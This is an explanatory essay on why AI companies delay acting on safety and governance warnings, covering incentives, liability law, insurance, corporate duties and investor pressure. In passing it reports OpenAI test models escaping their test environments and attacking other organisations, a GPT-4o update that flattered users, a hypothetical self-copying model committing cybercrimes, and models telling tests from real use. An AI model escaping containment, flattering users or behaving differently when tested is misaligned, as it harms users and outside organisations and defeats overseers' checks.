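# Why AI companies are slow to act on governance concerns: the incentives and the evidence

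## How a warning becomes a decision in an AI company

AI companies get warnings about their products from staff, outside researchers and the public, and they often take a long time to act on them. For example, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, employees told its leaders and board that the company's security was lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to get at its technology fairly easily. In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of the production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

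The usual explanation for such gaps is that companies have an incentive to delay, because safeguards take time and money, the harm falls mostly on others, and rivals are not waiting. That may well be right, but companies can be slow for other reasons too, and separating these reasons requires a few definitions. A governance concern is a reasoned claim that an AI system, or the way a company builds or releases it, needs a check, limit or safeguard it lacks. The concern counts as an early warning if it reached the company before the public knew much about the harm. Uptake is a change in what the company does because of the concern, so a blog post or a promise does not qualify. Delay is the time between a documented warning and uptake.

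### Who can stop what

Owners rarely intervene in individual product decisions. Those with enough votes can replace directors, and investors can decline to fund the next round, but both powers are poorly suited to getting a particular safeguard into a particular model. The board hires and fires the chief executive and can in principle forbid a release, but in practice it depends heavily on management to tell it about problems that might justify doing so.

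The chief executive and the other top executives can stop nearly anything, including a launch, a training run or a budget, but the one who decides a given issue may not be the chief executive. According to a Chinese-language account, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), OpenAI employees told The New York Times that many everyday security decisions fell to president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not deeply involved. An employee who wrote to Altman about security may therefore not have reached the person making the decision.

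Lower in the company, product managers decide what goes into a release and when it is ready, so they can hold a feature back, though this usually hurts their own record somewhat. Researchers can object or decline to do some of the work, which slows a project more often than it ends one. Responsible AI staff, whose job is to find and reduce the harms of AI products, mostly advise.

Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads reports on a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides. In a 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described a stronger body, a Deployment Safety Board shared with Microsoft, which approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability. A board like that can delay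 a release by withholding approval, whereas an advisory group has to persuade the people who decide.

### Five steps, and where a warning stalls

Before anything changes, somebody has to notice the problem, somebody has to report it, the people in charge have to believe it and give it resources, and then someone has to act.

Before a company can act on a problem, someone has to notice it, which can be hard. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), whose title is a typical reply, is about practitioners who encounter responsible AI (RAI) concerns in everyday work but don't feel called to lead on them. An engineer who thinks of fairness or safety as a matter for other people's models will overlook a problem in their own. Researchers on organisations also describe "ethical fading", in which people focus on targets such as growth or speed and lose sight of the moral side of a decision.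 *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies, along with "organisational silence", in which people habitually keep quiet when speaking up looks useless or risky.

A warning stalls at the second step when employees keep silent. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that three former OpenAI employees said in October 2026 that the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. According to 杨, OpenAI also says it has dedicated channels for safety concerns and takes every report seriously. Whichever account of the firings is correct, colleagues who believe the three will be more hesitant to use those channels.

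At the third step, the company weighs the warning against other evidence, and a hunch from a few specialists is hard to defend against numbers. In April 2025 OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tries the new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it released the update because users had responded well, and that this was the wrong call because the update flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively.

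Executives can also accept that a concern is reasonable and still commit no time or money to it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies based on interviews, surveys and workshops with people in the industry, and found frequent accounts of leaders pushing back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Two OpenAI employees got a similar response in 2026 when they wrote to executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no extra security followed, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). The models later broke out of their test environments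 and attacked other organisations.

The last step, assigning someone to act on the warning, can also fail. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, one product manager says of ethics and responsibility, "There's no clear action item sometimes." Engineering, legal, policy, security and product teams may each handle part of a problem and agree that it matters without any of them being responsible for fixing it.

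### Measuring uptake

Three things are worth measuring separately: how long the change took, how much changed, and whether the change lasted.

In the OpenAI security case, the delay lasted more than three and a half years, from some point before late 2022 to August 2026. The figure of a quarter of the production engineers comes from one unnamed person and measures effort rather than repairs. A few months is too short to know whether the change will last. The delay may also have been shorter for parts of the problem, since AsiaOne reports, without giving a date, that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work.

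OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o update looks very quick by comparison. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the whole update on April 28. This only restored the previous version, however. OpenAI also made the larger promise that behaviour problems would from then on block a launch even when the user metrics looked good. To check that promise, an outsider would need to find a later launch that OpenAI held back for such a reason.

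The words "because of" in the definition of uptake are also a problem. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents had already broken out of their tests. If the executive moved the engineers because of that, the company was responding to an incident, and the years of staff warnings may have contributed very little.

Sampling also distorts the record in two ways. A warning that never leads to change has no end date, so an average over the completed cases makes companies look faster than they are. Journalists look for old emails after something has gone wrong, so warnings that executives shelved without any harm following seldom make the news. Without those cases, nobody can say how good the executives' judgment was overall.

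### Incentives and their rivals

A company that takes two years to act on a warning may have had more to gain by waiting. The delay could also have happened because its people did not know enough, looked at the evidence and honestly thought the risk was small, or agreed about the danger but had no idea how to fix it.

All of these are plausible. On the state of knowledge, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. As for honest disagreement, the employees who complained about OpenAI's security pointed out that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects. OpenAI responds that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and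 that the shared repository does not contain the model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Two sensible people could look at those facts and be alarmed to different degrees. On fixes, more than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that the available tools and guidelines are too abstract to apply to a real product.

In the same review, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies rank responsible AI work below other AI development, which fits the incentive explanation. More than 120 also find that the people doing the work lack the expertise or training for it, which fits a rival explanation, that companies are slow because they lack knowledge. At least 81 studies must therefore be in both groups, so a reader can find plenty of support in the review for either explanation.

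The way to distinguish delays caused by incentives from delays with other causes is to ask whether the same people, with the same knowledge, would have acted sooner if the payoffs had been different. If so, incentives caused at least some of the delay.

To isolate the effect of incentives, one can look for cases where the payoffs changed but the company's knowledge did not. Deng and colleagues describe some. In several studies, work on making AI systems explainable won support inside the company once customers visibly wanted it, and practitioners often cite current or coming regulation to get their leaders to invest. A customer's request for a more transparent model changes what transparency is worth to the company but teaches engineers very little about the dangers of an opaque model. This is decent evidence for incentives, though it mostly consists of practitioners' own accounts of what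 persuaded their bosses, and only two of the 161 papers report a controlled experiment.

Companies change course most visibly after a public disaster, but a disaster is a much worse test of whether information or incentives moved them, because both change at once. OpenAI released a model update that flattered users and withdrew it within days. By then, the company understood the model's behaviour better, and many users had been exposed to it.

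Executives' statements at the time help somewhat. The reply to the two employees was about getting the models out on time and did not, on its face, dispute the risk, which points towards incentives. But someone who privately thought the risk was negligible might have written the same email.

What the people in charge had heard also matters. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, during hands-on testing of the GPT-4o update. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone called the version too "sycophantic" and warned against its release. Not knowing explains a good part of the mistake if OpenAI's account is right, but much less if the team gave that warning, in which case the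 appeal of a version that brought users back more often explains more.

The test can understate the effect of incentives, because incentives help determine what a company knows. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before April 2025 but had not built a check for it into its launch process. If incentives were the reason for that omission, holding knowledge fixed at the moment of launch leaves out part of their effect. It is therefore better to apply the test twice, to the decision itself and to the earlier choice of what to measure.

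### Policies without power

A company can also appear to act on a warning without doing so. Symbolic adoption means having a policy, team or board that does not affect decisions, whatever the reason.

Oversight can fail through ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language or structures for appearances and never intends them to constrain its decisions. Frimpong proposes the term "ethics suppression" for cases where the oversight is real and the commitment may be sincere, but the oversight loses influence as competitive pressure rises. Even though the committee still meets, reviewers get less time, their objections stop reaching anyone who can delay a launch, and responsibility is spread over too many departments.

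In principle, the committee's history can show whether it was always a formality or was worn down by pressure. If it was a formality, it should never have stopped anything important, even when the company was in less of a hurry. If pressure wore it down, it should have changed or delayed some launches during those earlier, slower periods.

Frimpong's evidence can't show how common suppression is. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and press reports, with no interviews and one researcher doing all the coding. A bigger problem is that Frimpong selected only companies that faced strong competitive pressure and had a documented controversy, internal dissent or dispute over AI ethics. Pressure and trouble will therefore appear together in the sample whether or not one causes the other, and there is no company under light pressure for comparison. Frimpong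 concedes that conflict is less visible at Microsoft but still counts the case as a sign that mature oversight is at risk. The concept is still useful because it directs attention to whether a reviewer could have stopped something. Outsiders can sometimes check that, while they mostly can't check whether the company was sincere.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that incentives cause the delay is an argument, and it helps to set out what it needs:

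1. Much of the harm from an AI system is external harm, meaning that it falls on people other than the company and its customers and that the company does not pay for it.
2. Acting on a warning costs the company time or money.
3. The people who decide feel that cost more than they feel the harm.
4. Nothing outside the company, such as a court, a regulator or a boycott, corrects the imbalance.

If all four hold, the company will probably act later than it would if it bore all the harm itself. This comparison does not imply that the company will never act or that its executives are callous, and a single case of the company acting quickly does not refute it.

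Any of the premises can fail in a given case. The second fails when a safeguard also makes the product easier to sell, as when customers ask for explainable systems. The third depends on who is deciding, since the same postponed launch would affect a product manager waiting for a promotion quite differently from a director worried about a lawsuit. The fourth weakens where regulators have real powers and companies expect those powers to be used.

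OpenAI's security troubles don't fit the first premise well. If a competitor or a foreign government steals the company's research, OpenAI bears much of the loss. Yet the employees said its leaders were slow to act, and some staff who spoke to those leaders concluded that they cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. If they were right, a company can neglect even a risk to itself when the burden of addressing it is certain and immediate but the harm is only possible.

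## Harms the company does not pay for

The theft of OpenAI's research hurts OpenAI, but other failures would mostly hurt outsiders, such as a pensioner who falls for a scam that a criminal wrote with a chatbot, or a hospital whose computers stop working after an attack that an AI model helped to plan. Damage like this is an external harm when the company does not pay for it. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI calls such harm the primary market failure in AI risk, because developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable models while people who had no say bear most of the risk.

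The private share is the fraction of the total harm that the company itself would bear through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or damage to its own business. The total includes customers' losses, which the company may also avoid paying for. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that software makers disclaim all liability in the contracts that users have to accept, while courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century.

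### Why the share is often small

Some harms are large in total but too small for any one victim to pursue. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a million people 50 dollars each, the total loss is 50 million dollars, but few of those people will consult a lawyer.

Other harms appear late or are hard to trace to AI. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence about AI risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess, so the executives who approved a release may have left the company before anyone can document its effects. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, and so never sue the AI tool's developer.

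Some harms are so large that a company's assets would not cover the damages a court could order it to pay. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that kills a million people. Even at a million dollars per death, the damages would be a trillion dollars. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets any worse.

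It is hard to say how close the leading developers are to this point. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether they could survive a judgment of 20 billion dollars, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many of the start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from investors. The largest of these companies have grown enormously since then, so it would now take a much bigger disaster to bankrupt them.

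Trout also doubts that bankruptcy explains most of the carelessness in the industry. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep 20 billion dollars in cash in case of an accident, though Trout acknowledges that studies of environmental damage find strong evidence that companies take less care when they could not pay for an accident. Still, a founder who expects AI to determine the future of humanity may well be thinking about more than the company's current assets.

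### What the courts have decided so far

The share of the harm that a company pays for also depends on who is legally responsible, which is unsettled in the United States. A law called Section 230 protects internet platforms from claims over what their users post. Fortune (2025) compares the platforms to a telephone company, which is not responsible for what callers say. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so the protection may not apply to them.

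OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case that arose after ChatGPT invented a connection between a radio host and an embezzlement scheme. It won by arguing that nobody could reasonably have taken the output as a statement of fact. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, testing whether Section 230 covers AI outputs would have risked a ruling that they are not speech at all, and the company could then have lost its constitutional protection as well.

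Courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects the algorithms that choose what social media users see, which are the nearest comparison to AI. A federal appeals court let some claims against TikTok proceed in 2024, but a New York appeals court held in July 2025 that Section 230 still protects such algorithms, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In litigation over social media addiction, a court refused Meta's request to undo a trial result. Meta expects to win on appeal, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

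The best-known AI ruling came in May 2025, when a federal court in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The case was brought by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records the company's argument that the chatbot's replies were protected speech and that product liability law does not apply to a service.

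Lawyers disagree about what else the court decided. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* say that it treated the chatbot as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that this question remained open. The question matters because the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was not careless. The two readings may conflict less than they seem to, because the court was deciding only whether the case could continue, and at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

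A chatbot's false statements can harm someone who is not a customer. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its Bard chatbot had produced false accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams let the suit proceed under ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later. In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that suit, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn.

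None of these AI rulings ordered a developer to pay damages. An executive therefore has to guess what a harm would cost the company, and a cautious one could guess high. Lawmakers have done little to reduce this uncertainty. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, S.B. 53, caps penalties at $1 million even for a disaster with over 50 deaths or losses above $1 billion, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out. For a billion-dollar accident, the maximum penalty would add 0.1 percent of the damage to what the company pays.

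### A delay in numbers

An invented example shows how much the company's share of a harm can matter. Suppose a company can fix a problem by postponing a release, at a cost of $20 million per week. The delay would cut the chance of a $5 billion harm by 2 percentage points, and the company would bear 10% of that harm.

Suppose a fix would lower the chance of a 5 billion dollar harm by 2 percentage points, and each week of delay costs 20 million dollars. The fix is worth 100 million dollars to society, which would justify a delay of up to five weeks. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm, the fix is worth 10 million dollars to it, and it would accept a delay of only half a week. If the fix takes three weeks, the company will release on schedule, even though waiting would have cost 60 million dollars and prevented 100 million in expected harm.

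The longest delay the company would accept rises in proportion to its private share:

| Private share | Value of the delay to the company | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | about 8 hours |
| 10% | $10 million | half a week |
| 40% | $40 million | two weeks |
| 60% | $60 million | three weeks |
| 100% | $100 million | five weeks |

Bankruptcy limits how much the company can lose. Suppose the law makes it pay for all the harm it causes, but it owns only 1 billion dollars. It can lose no more than that, so the delay is worth 20 million dollars to it, which justifies waiting one week. If the possible harm were 50 billion dollars instead of 5 billion, the company would still wait only one week, although society would accept a delay of 50 weeks.

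For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone knows the probabilities, that the fix brings its full benefit as soon as it is finished, and that people care only about the average loss, with no extra fear of disasters. It also assumes that society loses the same amount from a week of delay as the company does. In practice, customers also lose something when they have to wait for a useful product. But some of the revenue the company gives up goes to its rivals, which is a loss to the company but not to society, and that share can be large when companies are racing each other.

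The assumption about probabilities matters most for explaining real delays. An executive whose company would bear all of the harm, but who believes that the delay would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, would also stop at half a week. An outsider who sees a company refuse to wait three weeks therefore can't tell whether it refused because it would bear only a small share of the harm or because it thought the danger was low.

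### Where profit already pays for safety

Companies do spend money on safety voluntarily, often for commercial reasons, because safety can be part of a product's quality. For example, a chatbot that invents company policies annoys the businesses that use it. Trout argues that a developer that solved such confident fabrications, known as "hallucinations", would gain a large advantage over its competitors, because unreliability keeps customers from using AI for important work.

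Trout cites Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argue that market forces can partly or even wholly replace liability when customers are the ones at risk, since customers will pay less for a product they expect to hurt them. Some studies also find that greater liability did little or nothing to make products safer. However, the argument depends on customers being able to judge the danger. A company's reputation can guide them when they can't, but theorists find that reputation works less well as competition increases.

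*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how far these incentives go when one company provides a model and several others build products on it. In the paper's example, competing travel agencies use the same AI model to answer customers. The model cuts their costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking.

The game has four stages:

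1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own version.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. Their cost per sale is *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the extra cost of accidents with almost no safety training. The agency invests in *k* training examples and the provider in *n*. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's examples are less relevant to travel agencies than the agencies' own, and β determines how quickly more data reduces accidents.

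Competition among the agencies pushes safety spending up. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Each agency ignores its rivals' losses when it decides how much to spend, so together they invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five agencies and moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a small cut in one agency's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry.

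The provider's safety work helps every agency at once, but the provider earns money from it only through fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. For example, if the agencies pay by subscription and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider gets half. The agencies might all be better off if they jointly paid the provider to make the model safer, but each one negotiates alone, so nobody makes the offer. The provider may therefore invest too little in safety, even if the only goal is the industry's profit.

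This is an argument against the idea that competition always makes companies careless, but it has limits. Investment can exceed the level that maximises industry profit and still be too low for the public. Tsoy also finds that stronger competition can reduce total safety investment, because each agency makes less profit and so has less reason to spend. Most importantly, the model covers only everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more training data and that already cost someone in the market money. It excludes catastrophic risk, such as a rare disaster that mostly hurts people outside the market.

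Trout thinks the commercial incentive stops working at about the same point. Customers notice frequent errors that affect them, and companies compete to fix those. But customers have much less reason to reward a company for preventing a rare accident that would hurt other people. One of Trout's examples, published in December 2025, is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The 2026 attacks by OpenAI's test models came close to this, and California has since sued the company over them. Customers were not using those models at the time, so unhappy users could not have warned OpenAI that its tests were insecure.

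Customers can also reward behaviour that is bad for them, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Commercial pressure helps with harms that customers can recognise and dislike, but it can worsen harms that come from something they enjoy.

If one company funds basic safety research and publishes it, its competitors can use the results for free, so each company has a reason to let the others pay. Similarly, if a careless developer caused a serious accident, it would bear only part of the damage to AI's reputation, and its competitors would bear the rest. Trout compares such an accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry.

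### Making companies liable

The direct way to raise the private share is to make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the invented example, a rule that raised the share from 10% to 60% would make the three-week fix just worthwhile for the company, and no official would have to know about the fix.

Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the company was careless, and Trout notes that courts in practice compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. This is a serious weakness when the complaint is about delay, because if every developer takes a year to act on a certain kind of warning, a court may consider a year reasonable. Strict liability avoids the problem because the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless.

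Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could leave the public worse off even if it made AI safer. Many victims already have health insurance. If the developer's insurer has to cover the same injuries, people pay twice, because companies pass on the cost of liability in their prices. The safety gain would have to be larger than this extra cost. The objection is strongest for ordinary injuries and much weaker for disasters. Trout finds that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic AI accidents, so the developer's insurance would duplicate little existing cover.

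Moving liability from one company to another may also achieve nothing. In an extension of the model, Tsoy lets a regulator shift part of the agencies' accident costs to the provider. The provider raises its fees to match, and safety investment stays the same. Adding new liability does affect investment, in two opposite ways. Each accident costs more, which is a reason to prevent it, but the business also becomes less profitable, which reduces what everyone is willing to invest. The first effect is larger if safety work can prevent most of the accidents.

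Under any liability rule, a bankrupt company may be unable to pay for all the harm it caused. Noema proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost. A court could impose them after a smaller accident that the company can afford, to charge it for the risk of a larger one that it could not. This works only if the smaller accident happens first and the court can estimate how much worse it might have been.

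The Institute for Law & AI post calls for liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance but concedes that it would not solve the problem of safety research. A company that has to pay for accidents will try to prevent its own, but it still has little reason to pay for knowledge that mostly helps its competitors.

Liability could also change how a company handles internal warnings. An employee's email about a danger makes it harder for the company to claim later that it could not have known, which gives it a good reason to act on the email but also a reason to discourage employees from writing such emails. Something similar has happened in cybersecurity, where Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers bring in lawyers soon after an incident so that the findings are harder to use in court. As a result, insurers often do not know which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded.

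### Making companies buy insurance

Compulsory insurance is meant to deal with the bankruptcy problem. A company that could never pay for a disaster can still pay a yearly premium, and a premium that depends on how careful the company is gives it a reason to be careful now. The Institute for Law & AI argues in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, because a company that doesn't have to compensate its victims has no liability to insure.

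The invented company owns 1 billion dollars, is liable for everything and will wait only one week. If the law requires it to buy 2 billion dollars of liability insurance, and the insurer can see that the delay cuts the risk of a 5 billion dollar disaster by 2 percentage points, a fair premium falls by 40 million dollars. The company would still lose its own billion in such a disaster, so the delay also cuts its expected loss by 20 million. The delay is then worth 60 million dollars to the company, and it will wait three weeks. But if the insurer can't see the difference in risk, the premium stays the same and the company waits only one week.

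Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have this difficulty. They studied insurance against cyberattacks, where companies long had no duty to report most incidents and insurers had little data. Insurers mostly judged customers' security by questionnaire and based premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that AI will probably be even harder to insure, because there is little agreement on which safeguards work and because a failure in one widely used model could hit thousands of insured companies at once.

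Tech Policy Press views the same history more favourably and credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard practice. Both accounts can be true. Insurers can get companies to adopt a well-known safeguard, but Schwarcz and Wolff point out that insurers' questionnaires often miss how well a company has set it up.

Trout accepts that AI risks are hard to price but replies that government agencies would find them hard to judge too. Even a crude premium that rises with the size of a company's operations would discourage it from releasing too much too quickly, and an insurer can refuse to insure a company that lacks a basic safeguard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price AI risk, and so has a stake in the idea, though the company did not fund the research.

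In Trout's account, much depends on how the insurance requirement is designed. A bad one would cover many companies and many small harms, with limits of around $100 million, and would let insurers exclude catastrophes. It would also let the largest developers insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would do little to restrain them. A better one would apply to a few frontier developers, require at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, and ban self-insurance through subsidiaries.

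Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry pool the risk if the developers did not. The model is nuclear power, where a specialist insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay for the accident. The evidence Trout collects on pollution is mixed. Insurance sometimes led companies to pollute more when the pollution was small and frequent, but it appears to have reduced the harm from large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. However, inspectors know how to check a storage tank for leaks, and nobody yet has an equally dependable test for a frontier model.

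Schwarcz and Wolff would rather start with reporting, which California's S.B. 53 requires. If companies have to disclose their risks and incidents, insurers and regulators can gradually learn which safeguards work. They argue that governments could have required such disclosure in cybersecurity twenty years earlier, but assumed insurers would collect the data themselves.

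## Investors, capital and the duty to shareholders

A company's shareholders profit from an early release, but their returns also fall when the company pays for harm through damages or insurance premiums. Under US law, a board can nearly always postpone the release of a lucrative model because it might be dangerous, and defeat a shareholder who sues over the delay. The widespread belief that the law obliges directors to earn as much as possible for shareholders, and so forbids such a delay, is mostly wrong.

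### What directors owe

Many large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have shaped most of the rules on directors' duties. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves, and forbids them from knowingly letting the company break the law, even if that would be profitable. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before making decisions, by reading the reports, asking questions and taking enough time.

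Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake acted properly, and they mostly don't ask whether the decision was wise. To overcome that presumption, a shareholder must show a conflict of interest, bad faith, gross negligence in how the board reached its decision, or a decision with no rational business purpose. Most large companies' charters also spare directors from paying damages for carelessness.

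Suppose a board learns that a new model helps amateurs write malware, and delays its release by three months. A shareholder sues over the lost revenue. If the board replies that an attack using the model could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers, a court would very probably dismiss the case.

The myth has some basis. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the two men who controlled Craigslist, the classified-ads site. They had tried to limit the influence of eBay, a minority shareholder, arguing that this protected the site's public-service culture. The court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not openly set aside the shareholders' financial interest. Directors who are selling a company for cash must also seek the best price. A cautious board therefore needs a business reason, but it can easily find one for safety. Directors of a public benefit corporation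 have even more freedom to be cautious, since they must also weigh the public's interest, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains to investors.

The business judgment rule also protects a board that releases the malware-writing model on schedule, as long as no director knowingly breaks the law. Corporate law seldom forces a company to release an unsafe product or stops it from doing so.

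The main exception is the duty to monitor serious risks, which Delaware lawyers trace to a 1996 case about the health company Caremark. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to them, and must respond to any warnings it produces. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf have to prove that the directors never really tried to set up such a system or that they knowingly ignored warnings, and few succeed.

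Some shareholder suits over safety have got far enough to worry directors. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Two years later another Delaware court allowed a similar suit over Boeing's 737 Max, after two crashes killed 346 people, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

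An AI company's board could face the same kind of suit if it never asks about safety testing. But courts mostly apply the duty to monitor to lawbreaking and are reluctant to punish directors for a business risk that turned out badly. AI developers are still subject to few detailed safety rules of the kind that govern food and aircraft makers. Any damages also go to the company to cover its own loss. If a model hurts outsiders and the company never pays for it, shareholders have nothing to recover, so the duty is weakest where the company bears the smallest share of the harm.

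### The need to raise money

Investors can still press a company hard without help from the law, because it may need their money. OpenAI is privately held, so its results come from figures it gave investors, which reporters then obtained. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports its results for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises Anthropic's results from its securities filings.

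| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |

The revenue gap is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. The adjusted figures also leave out pay in shares. Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. It also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and as the shares rose in value, so did the liability it recorded for the notes.

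OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. Because its revenue doesn't cover its costs, it has to keep persuading investors that it is growing. Dina reports that new models, price cuts and a push into AI agents helped revenue recover. If OpenAI had delayed one of those models from July to October, the results that executives presented to investors in November would not have included that model's sales. Executives who are about to ask investors for billions of dollars therefore have a reason to avoid such a delay.

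Anthropic has much more financial room. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. It then raised $81.3 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei argued on the day of the listing that a stronger financial position would only strengthen the company's resolve to do the right thing. He has a point, since a company with that much cash can afford a bad quarter.

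Alphabet, Google's parent, earned $132 billion in 2025 and hardly depends on outside investors. If the need to raise money were the main cause of delay, Alphabet should be the quickest of the three to act on warnings and OpenAI the slowest. Nobody has measured this properly. Frimpong's study includes Google, which suggests that having plenty of cash is not enough to prevent delay, but its sample is too selective to be conclusive.

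### Spending promised in advance

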